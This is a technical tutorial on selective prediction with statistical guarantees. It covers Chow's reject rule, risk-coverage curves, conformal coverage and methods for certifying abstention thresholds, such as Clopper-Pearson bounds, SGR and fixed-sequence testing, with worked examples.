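# Selective Prediction with Guarantees: The Reject Option, Conformal Prediction and Mondrian Categories

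## Answering or abstaining: terms, data and kinds of guarantee

Selective prediction, also known as the reject option, lets a predictive model leave some inputs unanswered. For example, an image classifier can pass unclear X-rays to a radiologist, and a language model can reply that it does not know. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) described the idea as 60 years old when they applied it to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Chow's rule, from the early days of the field, gives the best point at which to abstain when the true probabilities are known.

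In practice, people usually have a trained model, a set of examples with known answers, and a requirement, such as that no more than one in ten of the answers shown to a user may be wrong. Several methods turn such a requirement into a rule with a proven guarantee. Some set a threshold on the model's confidence. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Its Mondrian variant calibrates separately in each category of input, so that the probability holds within a category such as medical questions, as well as on average over all questions. The methods often bound different probabilities, and it is easy to mistake one bound for another.

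### The selective predictor

A selective predictor consists of a model f, which gives an answer f(x) to every input x, and an acceptance rule g, which releases the answer if g(x) = 1 and abstains if g(x) = 0. The rule nearly always accepts an answer when its confidence score reaches a threshold. The score may be the largest probability that a classifier assigns to any label, or the gap between its two largest probabilities. Some papers use an uncertainty score instead, which reverses the comparison. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) accept an answer when its score is at or below the threshold.

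Treating the score as a probability and accepting every answer above 0.9 can fail badly. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, put 2,816 English multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. The model gave its chosen option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, but was right on only 65.6% of those. Even so, the error rate fell from 0.439 over all the questions to 0.098 over the most confident fifth. A score that is unreliable as a probability can therefore still be good for ranking, which is all that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method requires of it. Labelled data are then needed to choose the threshold.

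Three quantities describe how a selective predictor performs:

- acceptance rate = P(accepted)
- selective risk = P(wrong | accepted) = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted)
- joint error = P(accepted and wrong) = acceptance rate × selective risk

The selective risk is the error rate that a user experiences, since the user sees only accepted answers. It is also harder to handle mathematically, because the threshold changes both the numerator and the denominator. When the rule accepts nothing, the denominator is zero, and Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, leave the risk undefined. They certify a minimum acceptance rate as well as the risk, so that a system cannot qualify by refusing nearly everything.

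The joint error does not have this problem, but a bound on it is a weaker guarantee. It is the selective risk multiplied by the probability of answering, so it can never exceed the selective risk and may be far below it. If a system answers one input in five and its joint error is 0.10, half of its answers are wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend the joint error, which they call marginal deployment risk, when there is a fixed limit on total harm. Keeping it below α means that among m inputs the expected number of wrong accepted answers is at most αm, however many answers the system gives. When each accepted answer must be trustworthy on its own, they prefer an error measured per accepted item. Their definitions also allow graded losses between 0 and 1, such as the distance between a machine-written radiology report and an expert's,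 but for most purposes here an answer is either right or wrong.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has different meanings in selective prediction and conformal prediction. In selective prediction, it means the share of inputs that get an answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv define it this way, and Salem and colleagues give "participation" as a synonym. In conformal prediction, it means the probability that a prediction set contains the true label, as in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). A model can reach perfect coverage in the first sense by answering every question, even if most of its answers are wrong, and in the second by listing every possible label in each prediction set, which gives the user no information.

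Papers that combine the two fields use "coverage" in both senses. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses "coverage guarantee" for prediction intervals and, in the next paragraph, "selective coverage" for the share of inputs answered. Mariya's study also uses both senses, for the same model and questions. At a target of 90% coverage, Qwen's prediction sets contained the right option 90.5% of the time and included 2.51 of the four options on average. On the study's risk-coverage curve, by contrast, a coverage of 0.2 means the model answered a fifth of the questions.

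From here on, *acceptance rate* is the share of inputs answered and *set coverage* is the probability that the set contains the truth.

### Training, calibration and test data

Labelled examples serve three separate purposes. Training examples are used to fit the model and usually the confidence score too. Calibration examples, which were not used to fit the model, are used to set the threshold. Test examples are used to measure how well the finished system performs.

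The calibration set has to be fresh because a model tends to do better on examples it has trained on, and a threshold set on those would be too lenient for new ones. The usual guarantee also no longer applies if someone uses the calibration set to choose the model, even when the data are well behaved. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of someone who keeps whichever of two models does better on the calibration set and then calibrates it on that same set.

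Studies divide their data differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv split the standard validation set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, into two halves of about 5,000, one to choose the threshold and one to check the result. Mariya needed an extra portion because the study first rescaled the model's overconfident probabilities. In each of 100 random splits, a quarter of the questions went to fitting that correction, a quarter to conformal calibration and half to testing. Yu and Liu are stricter, fixing the candidate thresholds, the target error and the failure probability before they touch the last portion of data, which they use only once.

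Mariya's error rate of 0.098 for the most confident fifth, though, was measured on particular questions. It doesn't guarantee a similar rate on new ones, which would require a theorem.

### Exchangeability, and what "distribution-free" leaves out

The theorems require an assumption that links calibration examples to future inputs. This is usually exchangeability, which means that calibration and test examples are equally likely to arrive in any order. Formally, the joint distribution of the whole sequence stays the same under every permutation. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

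Exchangeable examples need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two yes-or-no variables that are both "yes" with probability 1/8, both "no" with probability 1/8, and take each of the two mixed outcomes with probability 3/8. The variables are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability is useful for conformal prediction because, ties aside, it makes a new example's score equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

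The assumption is about how the data arise, and if it fails, no property of the model can make up for that. Weather records violate it because each day's temperature depends on the day before. The data also violate it when a system is calibrated on general questions and then used in a hospital.

A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds whatever distribution the examples come from. In conformal prediction, the guarantee also holds even if the model is inaccurate. A guarantee is *finite-sample* if it holds at the actual size of the calibration set, rather than only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

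Neither word means that the output is useful. Mariya also tested Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a language model adapted to Arabic, on Arabic medical questions, and it answered 30.8% correctly. At a target of 0.90, its set coverage was 0.900, as the theory predicts. But the sets contained 89% of the options on average, and two thirds of the sets contained every option. Randomly chosen sets would have needed 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. A poor model meets its guarantee by excluding almost no options, and the counterpart in selective prediction is a system that abstains almost all the time.

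### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose a theorem puts an error probability at no more than α = 0.10. One has to ask what is random in that statement. A *marginal guarantee* averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the test input. It describes the procedure as a whole, across all the calibration sets that one might have collected. A *high-probability guarantee* concerns the threshold actually deployed: except with probability δ over the calibration draw, the error rate on future inputs is at most α. As a formula for the selective risk,

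P(selective risk of the chosen rule > α) ≤ δ,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9% on the image benchmark ImageNet, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. Here α is 0.02 and δ is 0.001, and the system still answered almost 60% of the test images.

A marginal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it leaves more to chance. It allows the system to err on nearly every input after an unusual calibration set, as long as such sets are rare enough that the average still meets the target. For prediction sets, coverage usually varies little from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 0.90, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the coverage from any one calibration set typically lies between 0.88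 and 0.92.

The marginal guarantees of conformal prediction also need only exchangeability, while high-probability guarantees generally need independent draws. To see why, suppose we shuffle 1,001 questions, calibrate on 1,000 and test on the one left over. The choice of calibration questions determines which question is left, so once they are fixed, the error rate on "future inputs" is 1 if the prediction set misses that question's answer and 0 otherwise. The average error rate over shuffles can be 0.10, but then one shuffle in ten has an error rate of 1, so no high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 can hold.

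Another kind of guarantee concerns the *false discovery rate* for a batch of inputs, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those the system accepts, with the share counted as zero if it accepts none. For a batch of one input, this rate equals the joint error, and as the batch grows it approaches the selective risk, as Bai and Jin point out.

| What is bounded | What is averaged over | Scope | Assumption |
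|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, at most α except with probability δ | Test inputs, for the one calibration set drawn | Overall | Independent draws |
| Joint error, at most α | Calibration draw and test input | Overall | Exchangeability |
| Set coverage, at least 1 − α | Calibration draw and test input | Overall | Exchangeability |
| Set coverage, at least 1 − α except with probability δ | Test inputs, for the one calibration set drawn | Overall | Independent draws |
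| Set coverage in each category, at least 1 − α | Calibration draw and test input from that category | Per category | Exchangeability |
| False discovery rate, at most α | Calibration draw and whole batch | Overall | Exchangeability |

The "scope" column matters because an overall guarantee allows errors to be concentrated in one group. If prediction sets always contain the true label for 90% of the population and never do for the rest, the set coverage is still 90%. *Category-conditional validity* rules this out by requiring the bound to hold within each category. The other quantities in the table also have per-category versions, which likewise need enough calibration examples from every category.

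A method's name does not reliably indicate which row it belongs in. Salem and colleagues describe conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses, as bounding the selective risk except with probability δ. Angelopoulos and Bates's theorem instead bounds an expected loss, averaged over the draw of calibration data, and requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises on any example as the rule becomes more cautious. The error rate among accepted answers does not always fall as the threshold rises, and they use a different method for that quantity.

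### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has answered 1,000 calibration questions with known correct answers, and we have sorted its responses from most to least confident. The target error is α = 0.10, and the failure probability, where a method uses one, is δ = 0.05.

| Accepted (most confident first) | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Wrong, as a share of accepted | Accepted and wrong, as a share of all 1,000 |
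|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 600 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| 700 | 63 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| 800 | 104 | 0.80 | 0.130 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last two columns estimate the selective risk and the joint error, and the answer depends on which one is used. Accepting the top 800 narrowly misses the target on joint error and clearly misses it on selective risk. Accepting 700 meets both on these questions. Another 1,000 questions would give somewhat different counts, so an observed 9% does not show that the true selective risk is below 10%, let alone with what probability.

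The questions also come from two categories. Of the top 600, 480 are general questions with 18 wrong answers (3.75%), and 120 are medical questions with 24 wrong answers (20%). Someone who looked only at the overall error rate of 7% would not know that the rate for accepted medical answers is twice what the target allows.

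## The reject option and the trade-off between error and acceptance

In the running example, the error rate among accepted answers falls from 25% to 2% as the model answers fewer questions. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out a rule for the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals in machines that read digits printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Chow published the rule in 1957 and a fuller analysis of the trade-off in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

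### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a refusal costs c. Suppose also that we know the true probability of every class given the input x, and write m(x) for the largest of them. If the system answers, it should choose the most probable class, and its expected cost is 1 − m(x), the probability that this class is wrong. If it abstains, the cost is c. It should therefore answer exactly when 1 − m(x) ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

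accept x when m(x) ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.10, the system answers when some class is at least 90% probable. The same rule applies to other losses, with c equal to the extra loss from a refusal over a correct answer, divided by the extra loss from an error over a correct answer. The most probable of n classes always has a probability of at least 1/n, so the system never abstains once c exceeds 1 − 1/n. For a question with four options, that limit is 0.75.

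Chow's 1957 paper also proved that no other rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors. Suppose another rule accepts the same share of inputs. Every input that only Chow's rule accepts has a largest class probability of at least 1 − c, and every input that only the other rule accepts has a smaller one. These two groups are equally large, so the other rule cannot make fewer errors. Someone who cannot assign a value to c should therefore still use a threshold on m(x), but has to choose it another way.

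### How many errors a refusal removes

Chow's 1970 paper relates the error rate E to the reject rate R. Both are shares of all inputs, so E is the joint error and R is one minus the acceptance rate. Suppose we lower c by a small amount Δ. Every input that the rule newly rejects had an error probability between c − Δ and c. If these inputs make up a share ΔR of the total, the joint error falls by about c × ΔR. In the limit,

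dE/dR = −c and E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ s dR(s).

The minus sign in front of the integral makes E positive, since R falls as the permitted error probability s rises. At c = 0.10, rejecting another 1% of inputs removes errors on only 0.1% of inputs, because nine in ten of the newly rejected answers would have been right. As c falls, each further rejection removes fewer errors, so avoiding the last few errors means rejecting many correct answers for each error removed.

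Since no accepted input has an error probability above c, the joint error is at most c times the acceptance rate. The selective risk is the joint error divided by the acceptance rate, so it is at most c. If we knew the true probabilities, setting c = α would keep the selective risk within the target without a calibration set.

One of Chow's examples illustrates the integral. Two classes are equally common, and a single measurement is uniform between 0 and 1 for one class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. They make up 3/8 of all inputs, and the better guess is wrong with probability 1/3 on each. The reject rate therefore drops from 3/8 to 0 in one step at s = 1/3, and the integral gives a joint error of 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8. The system can answer everything and err on 1/8 of inputs, or refuse 3/8 of them and never err. No threshold gives a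 result in between, because all the ambiguous inputs have the same score. To get one, the system would have to accept some of these inputs at random.

The integral uses only the reject rate, which a machine can record without access to the correct answers. Chow proposed it as a low-effort way to estimate error rates, since finding actual errors usually requires human inspection.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

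This shortcut fails when the model's probabilities are wrong. In *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), Fukunaga and Kessell simulated two classes of normally distributed measurements in eight dimensions. They estimated the means and covariances from samples, as one would in practice, and put these estimates into Chow's formula. The predicted error rate was far below the classifier's actual error rate.

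A language model's estimate of its own error can be off by even more, as Qwen's was on Mariya's medical questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while actual loss ranged from 3% for extracting structured data to 80% for one set of open-ended questions.

A threshold on the score remains the best rule as long as the model ranks its answers correctly. If the ranking is wrong, moving the threshold cannot restore the best trade-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) concludes that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a model is overconfident when it answers "benign" but not when it answers "malignant", a stricter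 threshold for "benign" can partly correct for this.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A large class probability means that the model can tell the classes apart at this input, but the model may never have seen anything like the input before. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work by Hendrickx and colleagues in distinguishing two reasons to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* applies where classes overlap or where mislabelled training examples have blurred the boundary between them. *Novelty rejection* applies where the model had little or no training data, because such inputs are rare or because the data have changed since training.

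Chow's rule rejects ambiguous measurements, but it can accept unfamiliar ones. When two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same variance, it rejects measurements close to the midpoint between the two means. With means of 0 and 4, a standard deviation of 1 and c = 0.10, it rejects everything between about 1.45 and 2.55. A measurement of 40 resembles neither class, but the rule accepts it because the formula gives the class centred on 4 a probability of almost exactly 1. To catch this case, a system needs a different score, such as the distance to the nearest training examples. More data from the unfamiliar region can also help, but no amount of data will separate classes that really overlap on the available measurements.

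### Abstaining where hypotheses disagree

Chow's 1957 paper also described an error-free system. If each printed character can produce only a limited range of signals, the machine can avoid errors by accepting a signal only when exactly one character could have produced it. This requires knowing the ranges in advance.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), showed how a classifier learned from examples can avoid errors by abstaining. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that some rule in a known class of hypotheses labels every input correctly. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the training examples and answers only where they all agree. The correct rule is among them, so a unanimous answer is always correct. The selective risk is therefore exactly zero, with no failure probability δ, even if the test inputs come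 from a different distribution than the training inputs.

Avoiding all errors lowers the acceptance rate. Suppose the right answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off on a line. If the highest "no" in the training data is at 3.1 and the lowest "yes" is at 3.6, the learner must abstain between them. A new input can land in this gap only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every training input on its side. Among the m training inputs and the new one, at most two can be the closest on their side, if there are no ties. If the inputs are also exchangeable, the probability of abstaining is at most 2/(m + 1), which is under 0.2% for 1,000 training examples.

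With other classes of hypotheses, the learner may have to abstain far more often. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, and each hypothesis draws a straight line and answers "yes" on one side of it and "no" on the other. Even if every training example is a "yes", a line can separate any new point from all of them. Some hypothesis that fits the data then answers "no" at that point while another answers "yes", so the learner abstains on every input it has not already seen. Label noise is a worse problem because one wrong label is enough to eliminate the correct rule, which undermines the guarantee.

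### Setting a cost, an error limit or an acceptance rate

Chow's cost c is often hard to choose. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu, 2019) reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener rejected cost models for this reason. The paper's own method caps the number of refusals, which suits a team of analysts who can investigate only so many cases. The paper does use costs for fraud detection, where the amounts are known. If a wrong decision loses the whole payment, a $50 investigation gives a c of 0.05 for a $1,000 payment and 10 for a $5 payment, so the system should never refer the $5 payment to an analyst, however uncertain the model is.

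When no cost is specified, one can limit the error and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the acceptance rate and minimise the error. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) looks for the fewest abstentions that keep the joint error at or below α. The table compares several requirements on the running example, assuming that errors are spread evenly between the listed ranks.

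| Requirement | Answers accepted, of 1,000 | Wrong, as a share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal costs 0.10 of an error | 400 | 4% |
| Refusal costs 0.25 of an error | 700 | 9% |
| Selective risk at most 0.10 | about 722 | 10% |
| Joint error at most 0.10 | about 790 | 12.6% |

Counting each refusal as 0.10 of an error leads to far fewer answers than limiting selective risk to 0.10. With that weight on refusals, an additional answer is worth accepting only if its own chance of error is below 0.10. Of the answers ranked 401 to 600, 13% are wrong, so it is better to refuse them. The limit applies to the average error rate of all accepted answers, so very reliable answers can offset unreliable ones. The answers ranked 601 to 700 are wrong 21% of the time, yet including them raises the average only to 9%. Accepting 700 answers is the best choice only if a refusal counts as between 0.21 and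 0.41 of an error. Someone who sets α = 0.10 may not realise that the limit implies such a weight.

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a network to predict and abstain at the same time, for a fixed acceptance rate. Most earlier systems put a threshold on the confidence of a network trained to answer every input. SelectiveNet's training loss is the selective risk plus a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall from the target acceptance rate. An auxiliary output predicts on every training example, because the network might otherwise concentrate on a subset before it has learned useful features.

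On the CIFAR-10 images, at an acceptance rate of 70%, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.32%, against 0.42% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its largest class probability. At 95%, the figures were 4.16% and 4.55%. Training did not fix the acceptance rate precisely. A network trained to accept 75% of images accepted 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on n fresh images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true acceptance rate is then within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target, or about 1.9 percentage points for 5,000 images and δ = 0.05. Because this step controls only the acceptance rate, it needs no labels and does not bound the error rate.

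### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the selective risk at every acceptance rate. The plot below shows the curve for the running example turned on its side, with the acceptance rate running down the page and the selective risk running to the right. The dotted line marks the target of 0.10.

```
     0       0.05      0.10      0.15      0.20      0.25
     +---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
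0.2  |   *               :
0.3  |                   :
0.4  |       *           :
0.5  |                   :
0.6  |             *     :
0.7  |                 * :
0.8  |                   :     *
0.9  |                   :
1.0  |                   :                             *
```

The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates. If we join the points with straight lines and treat the risk as constant over the first 200 answers, the area here is about 0.078. A score unrelated to correctness would give 0.25, since the error rate would be the same at every acceptance rate. A perfect score, which ranks all 750 correct answers above all 250 wrong ones, would give about 0.034. The area is therefore a reasonable way to compare scores for the same model on the same questions.

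The area is less useful for choosing a threshold, partly because it includes acceptance rates that nobody intends to use. For example, a second score might make no errors in its top 400 answers, 48 in its top 600, 77 in its top 700 and 120 in its top 800. Its area is about 0.071, which is better than the original score's. But with 700 accepted answers its error rate is 11%, which misses the target that the original score meets.

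The curve also depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. Cubing every positive score leaves the curve unchanged but moves every threshold, so we cannot determine which threshold to set from the area alone. Even the full curve, with its thresholds marked, describes only one sample. If the true selective risk were exactly 10%, a sample of 700 accepted answers would contain 63 or fewer errors about one time in five. A certified threshold has to allow for this sampling variation.

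### The minimum share of inputs to refuse

Some targets require a great deal of abstention whatever the score. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and suppose that μ is above α. Let p be the acceptance rate. The accepted answers can contribute at most αp to the total error, and the refused inputs at most 1 − p, which happens if the model would have been wrong on all of them. Therefore

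μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte presents this bound as a check to make before any calibration, calls the algebra elementary, and credits Chow and later authors with the underlying theory. In the running example, μ = 0.25 and α = 0.10, so the system must refuse at least 0.15/0.90 = 16.7% of questions. With a perfect score, the system would reach this minimum by refusing 167 wrong answers and accepting the other 833, of which 83 would be wrong. With the actual score, it has to refuse about 278 to meet the target on these questions. The difference of about 11 percentage points comes from imperfect ranking, so a better score could reduce it. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the selective risk would stay at 25% however much the system refused, and it could meet the target only by answering nothing.

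A limit on the joint error allows a lower minimum refusal rate. The refused inputs must account for at least μ − α of the error, so the system must refuse at least 15% of inputs.

For graded losses that never exceed some M below 1, Kotte replaces the denominator with M − α, which raises the floor because each refusal removes less loss. Since μ is only an estimate, Kotte also corrects for sampling error. With 1,000 labelled questions, this correction lowers the floor in the running example from 16.7% to 11.9%, at 97.5% confidence.

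In Kotte's experiments, the floor was often high. On a task of finding names in text, with a target of 0.10, a model with 72 billion parameters had a base loss of 0.24 and would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters had a base loss of 0.42 and would have to abstain on at least 35.6%. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the average loss of five models was 0.804, so a system with that loss would have to abstain on at least 78.2% of questions to meet the same target. Lowering these floors requires improving the model or relaxing the target; more calibration data does not help.

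## Choosing a threshold with a high-probability bound on accepted errors

A certified threshold needs a margin for sampling error, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and its successors calculate. These methods give a high-probability guarantee on the selective risk, assuming independent draws. *LEC* (2025), a competing method, gives a marginal guarantee instead.

### One threshold fixed in advance

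Suppose we choose a threshold before looking at any calibration data. The system then refuses each calibration example, answers it correctly or answers it wrongly. Dong and Shinnou (2026) show in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that if the system accepts m examples, the number of wrong answers among them has a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R, the true selective risk. Their theorem assumes only exchangeability, but this step of the proof relies on independent draws.

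We observe k wrong answers among the m and want an upper limit on R. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were b. If the true risk were higher than b, this probability would be below δ. The bound can therefore fall below the true risk only if the sample contains unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

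We can check a target α without solving the equation by computing the probability of k or fewer errors when the true risk is exactly α. If this probability is at most δ, the bound is at most α and the threshold passes. The table shows this check for the running example, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, treating each row as a threshold we fixed in advance.

| Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit on selective risk | Chance of so few errors if the true risk is 10% |
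|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | under 0.001 |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.0% | under 0.001 |
| 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 0.007 |
| 700 | 63 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 0.21 |
| 800 | 104 | 13.0% | 15.1% | over 0.99 |

If the true risk were 10%, we would expect 60 errors among 600 answers, and the probability of 42 or fewer would be about 0.7%. We can therefore certify the threshold that accepts 600 answers. For 700 answers at the same risk, the probability of 63 or fewer errors is about 21%, far above δ, so we cannot certify the threshold that accepts 700.

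A simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed error rate. The resulting limit is also valid but higher, at 12.0% for the top 600 and 10.1% for the top 400, so the formula would not certify any row of the table. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial calculation because it gives a lower limit.

### The smallest sample that can certify a target

If all m accepted answers are correct, only the j = 0 term remains in the equation, and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m). It is at most α when (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, which gives

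m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At δ = 0.05, certifying a 10% error rate takes at least 29 accepted examples with no errors. Certifying 5% takes 59, and certifying 1% takes 299. For a target error rate α, the number required is roughly 3/α. With Hoeffding's formula, the 10% target would require 150 error-free examples.

These minimums count only accepted examples, so a system that answers a fifth of its inputs needs about five times as many labelled examples in total. Each error among the accepted answers raises the minimum. For a 10% limit on the error rate, it rises from 29 with no errors to 46 with one and 61 with two.

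Choosing among several thresholds raises the minimum further. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied small calibration sets for seven open-weight language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With δ = 0.10 and 20 candidate thresholds, the minimum for a 10% target is 51 error-free examples, against 22 for a single threshold. One model was wrong on 8.9% of problems and had 74 calibration examples. To certify even that error rate, the 58 answers with the highest confidence scores would all have had to be correct.

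### Why the loosest passing threshold is not safe

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for a threshold that we choose without looking at the calibration data. In practice, people compute the bound at many thresholds and want to deploy the one that accepts the most answers. If each test uses the full δ, the overall failure probability can be well above δ.

Suppose the confidence score is useless and the true selective risk is just over 10% at every threshold, so any certificate for 10% would be wrong. We try three thresholds, which accept 29, 46 and 61 calibration examples. The first passes if it has no errors, the second if it has at most one, and the third if it has at most two. Each passes with a probability of just under 5%. Their results are correlated, because the looser thresholds accept everything the stricter ones do, but they can differ. For example, if there is one error among the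 first 29 answers and the next 17 are correct, the strictest threshold fails and the next one passes.

The strictest threshold passes with probability 4.7%. In another 2.5% of cases, the strictest threshold fails but the threshold at 46 passes, and in a further 1.8%, only the threshold at 61 passes. Deploying the loosest threshold that passes would therefore produce a wrong certificate 9.0% of the time, almost twice the permitted rate. Testing more thresholds would make wrong certificates even more frequent.

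Recent papers still use this procedure. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) treats every distinct calibration score as a candidate threshold, computes each Clopper-Pearson bound at δ = 0.10, and keeps the passing threshold that accepts the most claims. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a correction that divides δ among the candidates, but the algorithm printed in their paper checks every calibration score at the full δ, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the algorithm as printed.

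### Dividing the failure probability

One way to fix this is to divide δ among the tests. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, however strongly the tests are correlated. This is called a *union bound*, and dividing δ equally is called a *Bonferroni correction*.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), keeps the number of tests small by using a binary search. With n calibration examples, it works as follows:

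1. Sort the examples by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ/⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below α, move halfway towards the loosest threshold still under consideration. Otherwise, move halfway towards the strictest.
5. Repeat for ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, then return the last threshold and its bound.

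For 1,000 examples there are ten steps, each with a failure probability of 0.005. In the running example, if we assume errors are spread evenly between the listed ranks, SGR first accepts 500 answers, which pass. It then tries 750 and 625, which both fail, and 562, which pass. The search ends at about 590. SGR cannot certify 600 because the probability for that row, 0.007, is above 0.005. The last threshold SGR tests may narrowly fail, so a user should check that the returned bound is below the target.

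The proof treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses earlier results to choose later thresholds. The guarantee still holds if the thresholds come from a preset grid and the true risk never falls as the threshold gets looser. Then, if a safe threshold fails its test, the search moves only to stricter ones, which are also safe. A wrong certificate can therefore arise in only one sequence of at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests. If the true risk can fall as the threshold gets looser, this argument does not cover every case.

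Geifman and El-Yaniv used SGR to obtain the 2017 guarantee of a 2% error on ImageNet described earlier. They calibrated ResNet-50, an image classifier, on about 25,000 images. On another 25,000, the system accepted 59.35% and was wrong on 1.89% of those. VGG-16, an older network, accepted 53.5% at the same target. Across 38 combinations of dataset, network and target, the test error never exceeded the bound. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

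With a union bound over a fixed grid, the guarantee doesn't depend on how we search the thresholds. We choose K thresholds before seeing any calibration outcomes, compute each bound with δ/K, and deploy the loosest threshold that passes. All K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so we may choose any passing threshold. Dong and Shinnou suggest spacing the grid evenly over the range of scores or taking quantiles from a separate pilot sample.

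The grid can also consist of ranks, such as the top 100 and the top 200. The threshold is then the score of a calibration example. Balaji leaves that example out of the count and accepts only inputs with strictly higher scores, which keeps the binomial argument exact.

The same division of δ can provide separate bounds for groups of inputs, such as medical and general questions.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

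The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tested, so a finer grid makes each test stricter. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes how to test many thresholds without dividing δ. For each threshold, the framework tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold. Any method that limits the probability of one or more false rejections to δ gives a valid choice.

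*Fixed-sequence testing* is one such method. We order the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, and test each in turn at the full δ. We stop at the first failure and deploy the last threshold that passed. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same approach to lengthen lists of recommendations until the next addition fails the test.

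Fixed-sequence testing certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ. It can do so only if the first threshold in the order with true risk above α passes its test, because otherwise the procedure stops there or earlier. The true risks and the preset order determine which threshold this is, regardless of the calibration sample, so its test is a single test at a fixed threshold and passes with probability at most δ. In the example with 29, 46 and 61 accepted answers, fixed-sequence testing issues a wrong certificate only if the first 29 contain no errors. This happens with probability 4.7%, whereas taking the loosest threshold that passes gives a wrong certificate with probability 9.0%.

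The guarantee holds even if the risk rises and falls as the threshold gets looser, though the procedure may then stop early and accept fewer answers than it could have.

The table compares the methods on the running example, again assuming that errors are spread evenly between the listed ranks.

| Procedure | Failure probability allowed per test | Answers certified, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over the six listed thresholds | 0.0083 | 600 |
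| Union bound over 1,001 thresholds | 0.00005 | about 440 |
| SGR, ten steps | 0.005 | about 590 |
| Fixed sequence over the six listed thresholds | 0.05 | 600 |
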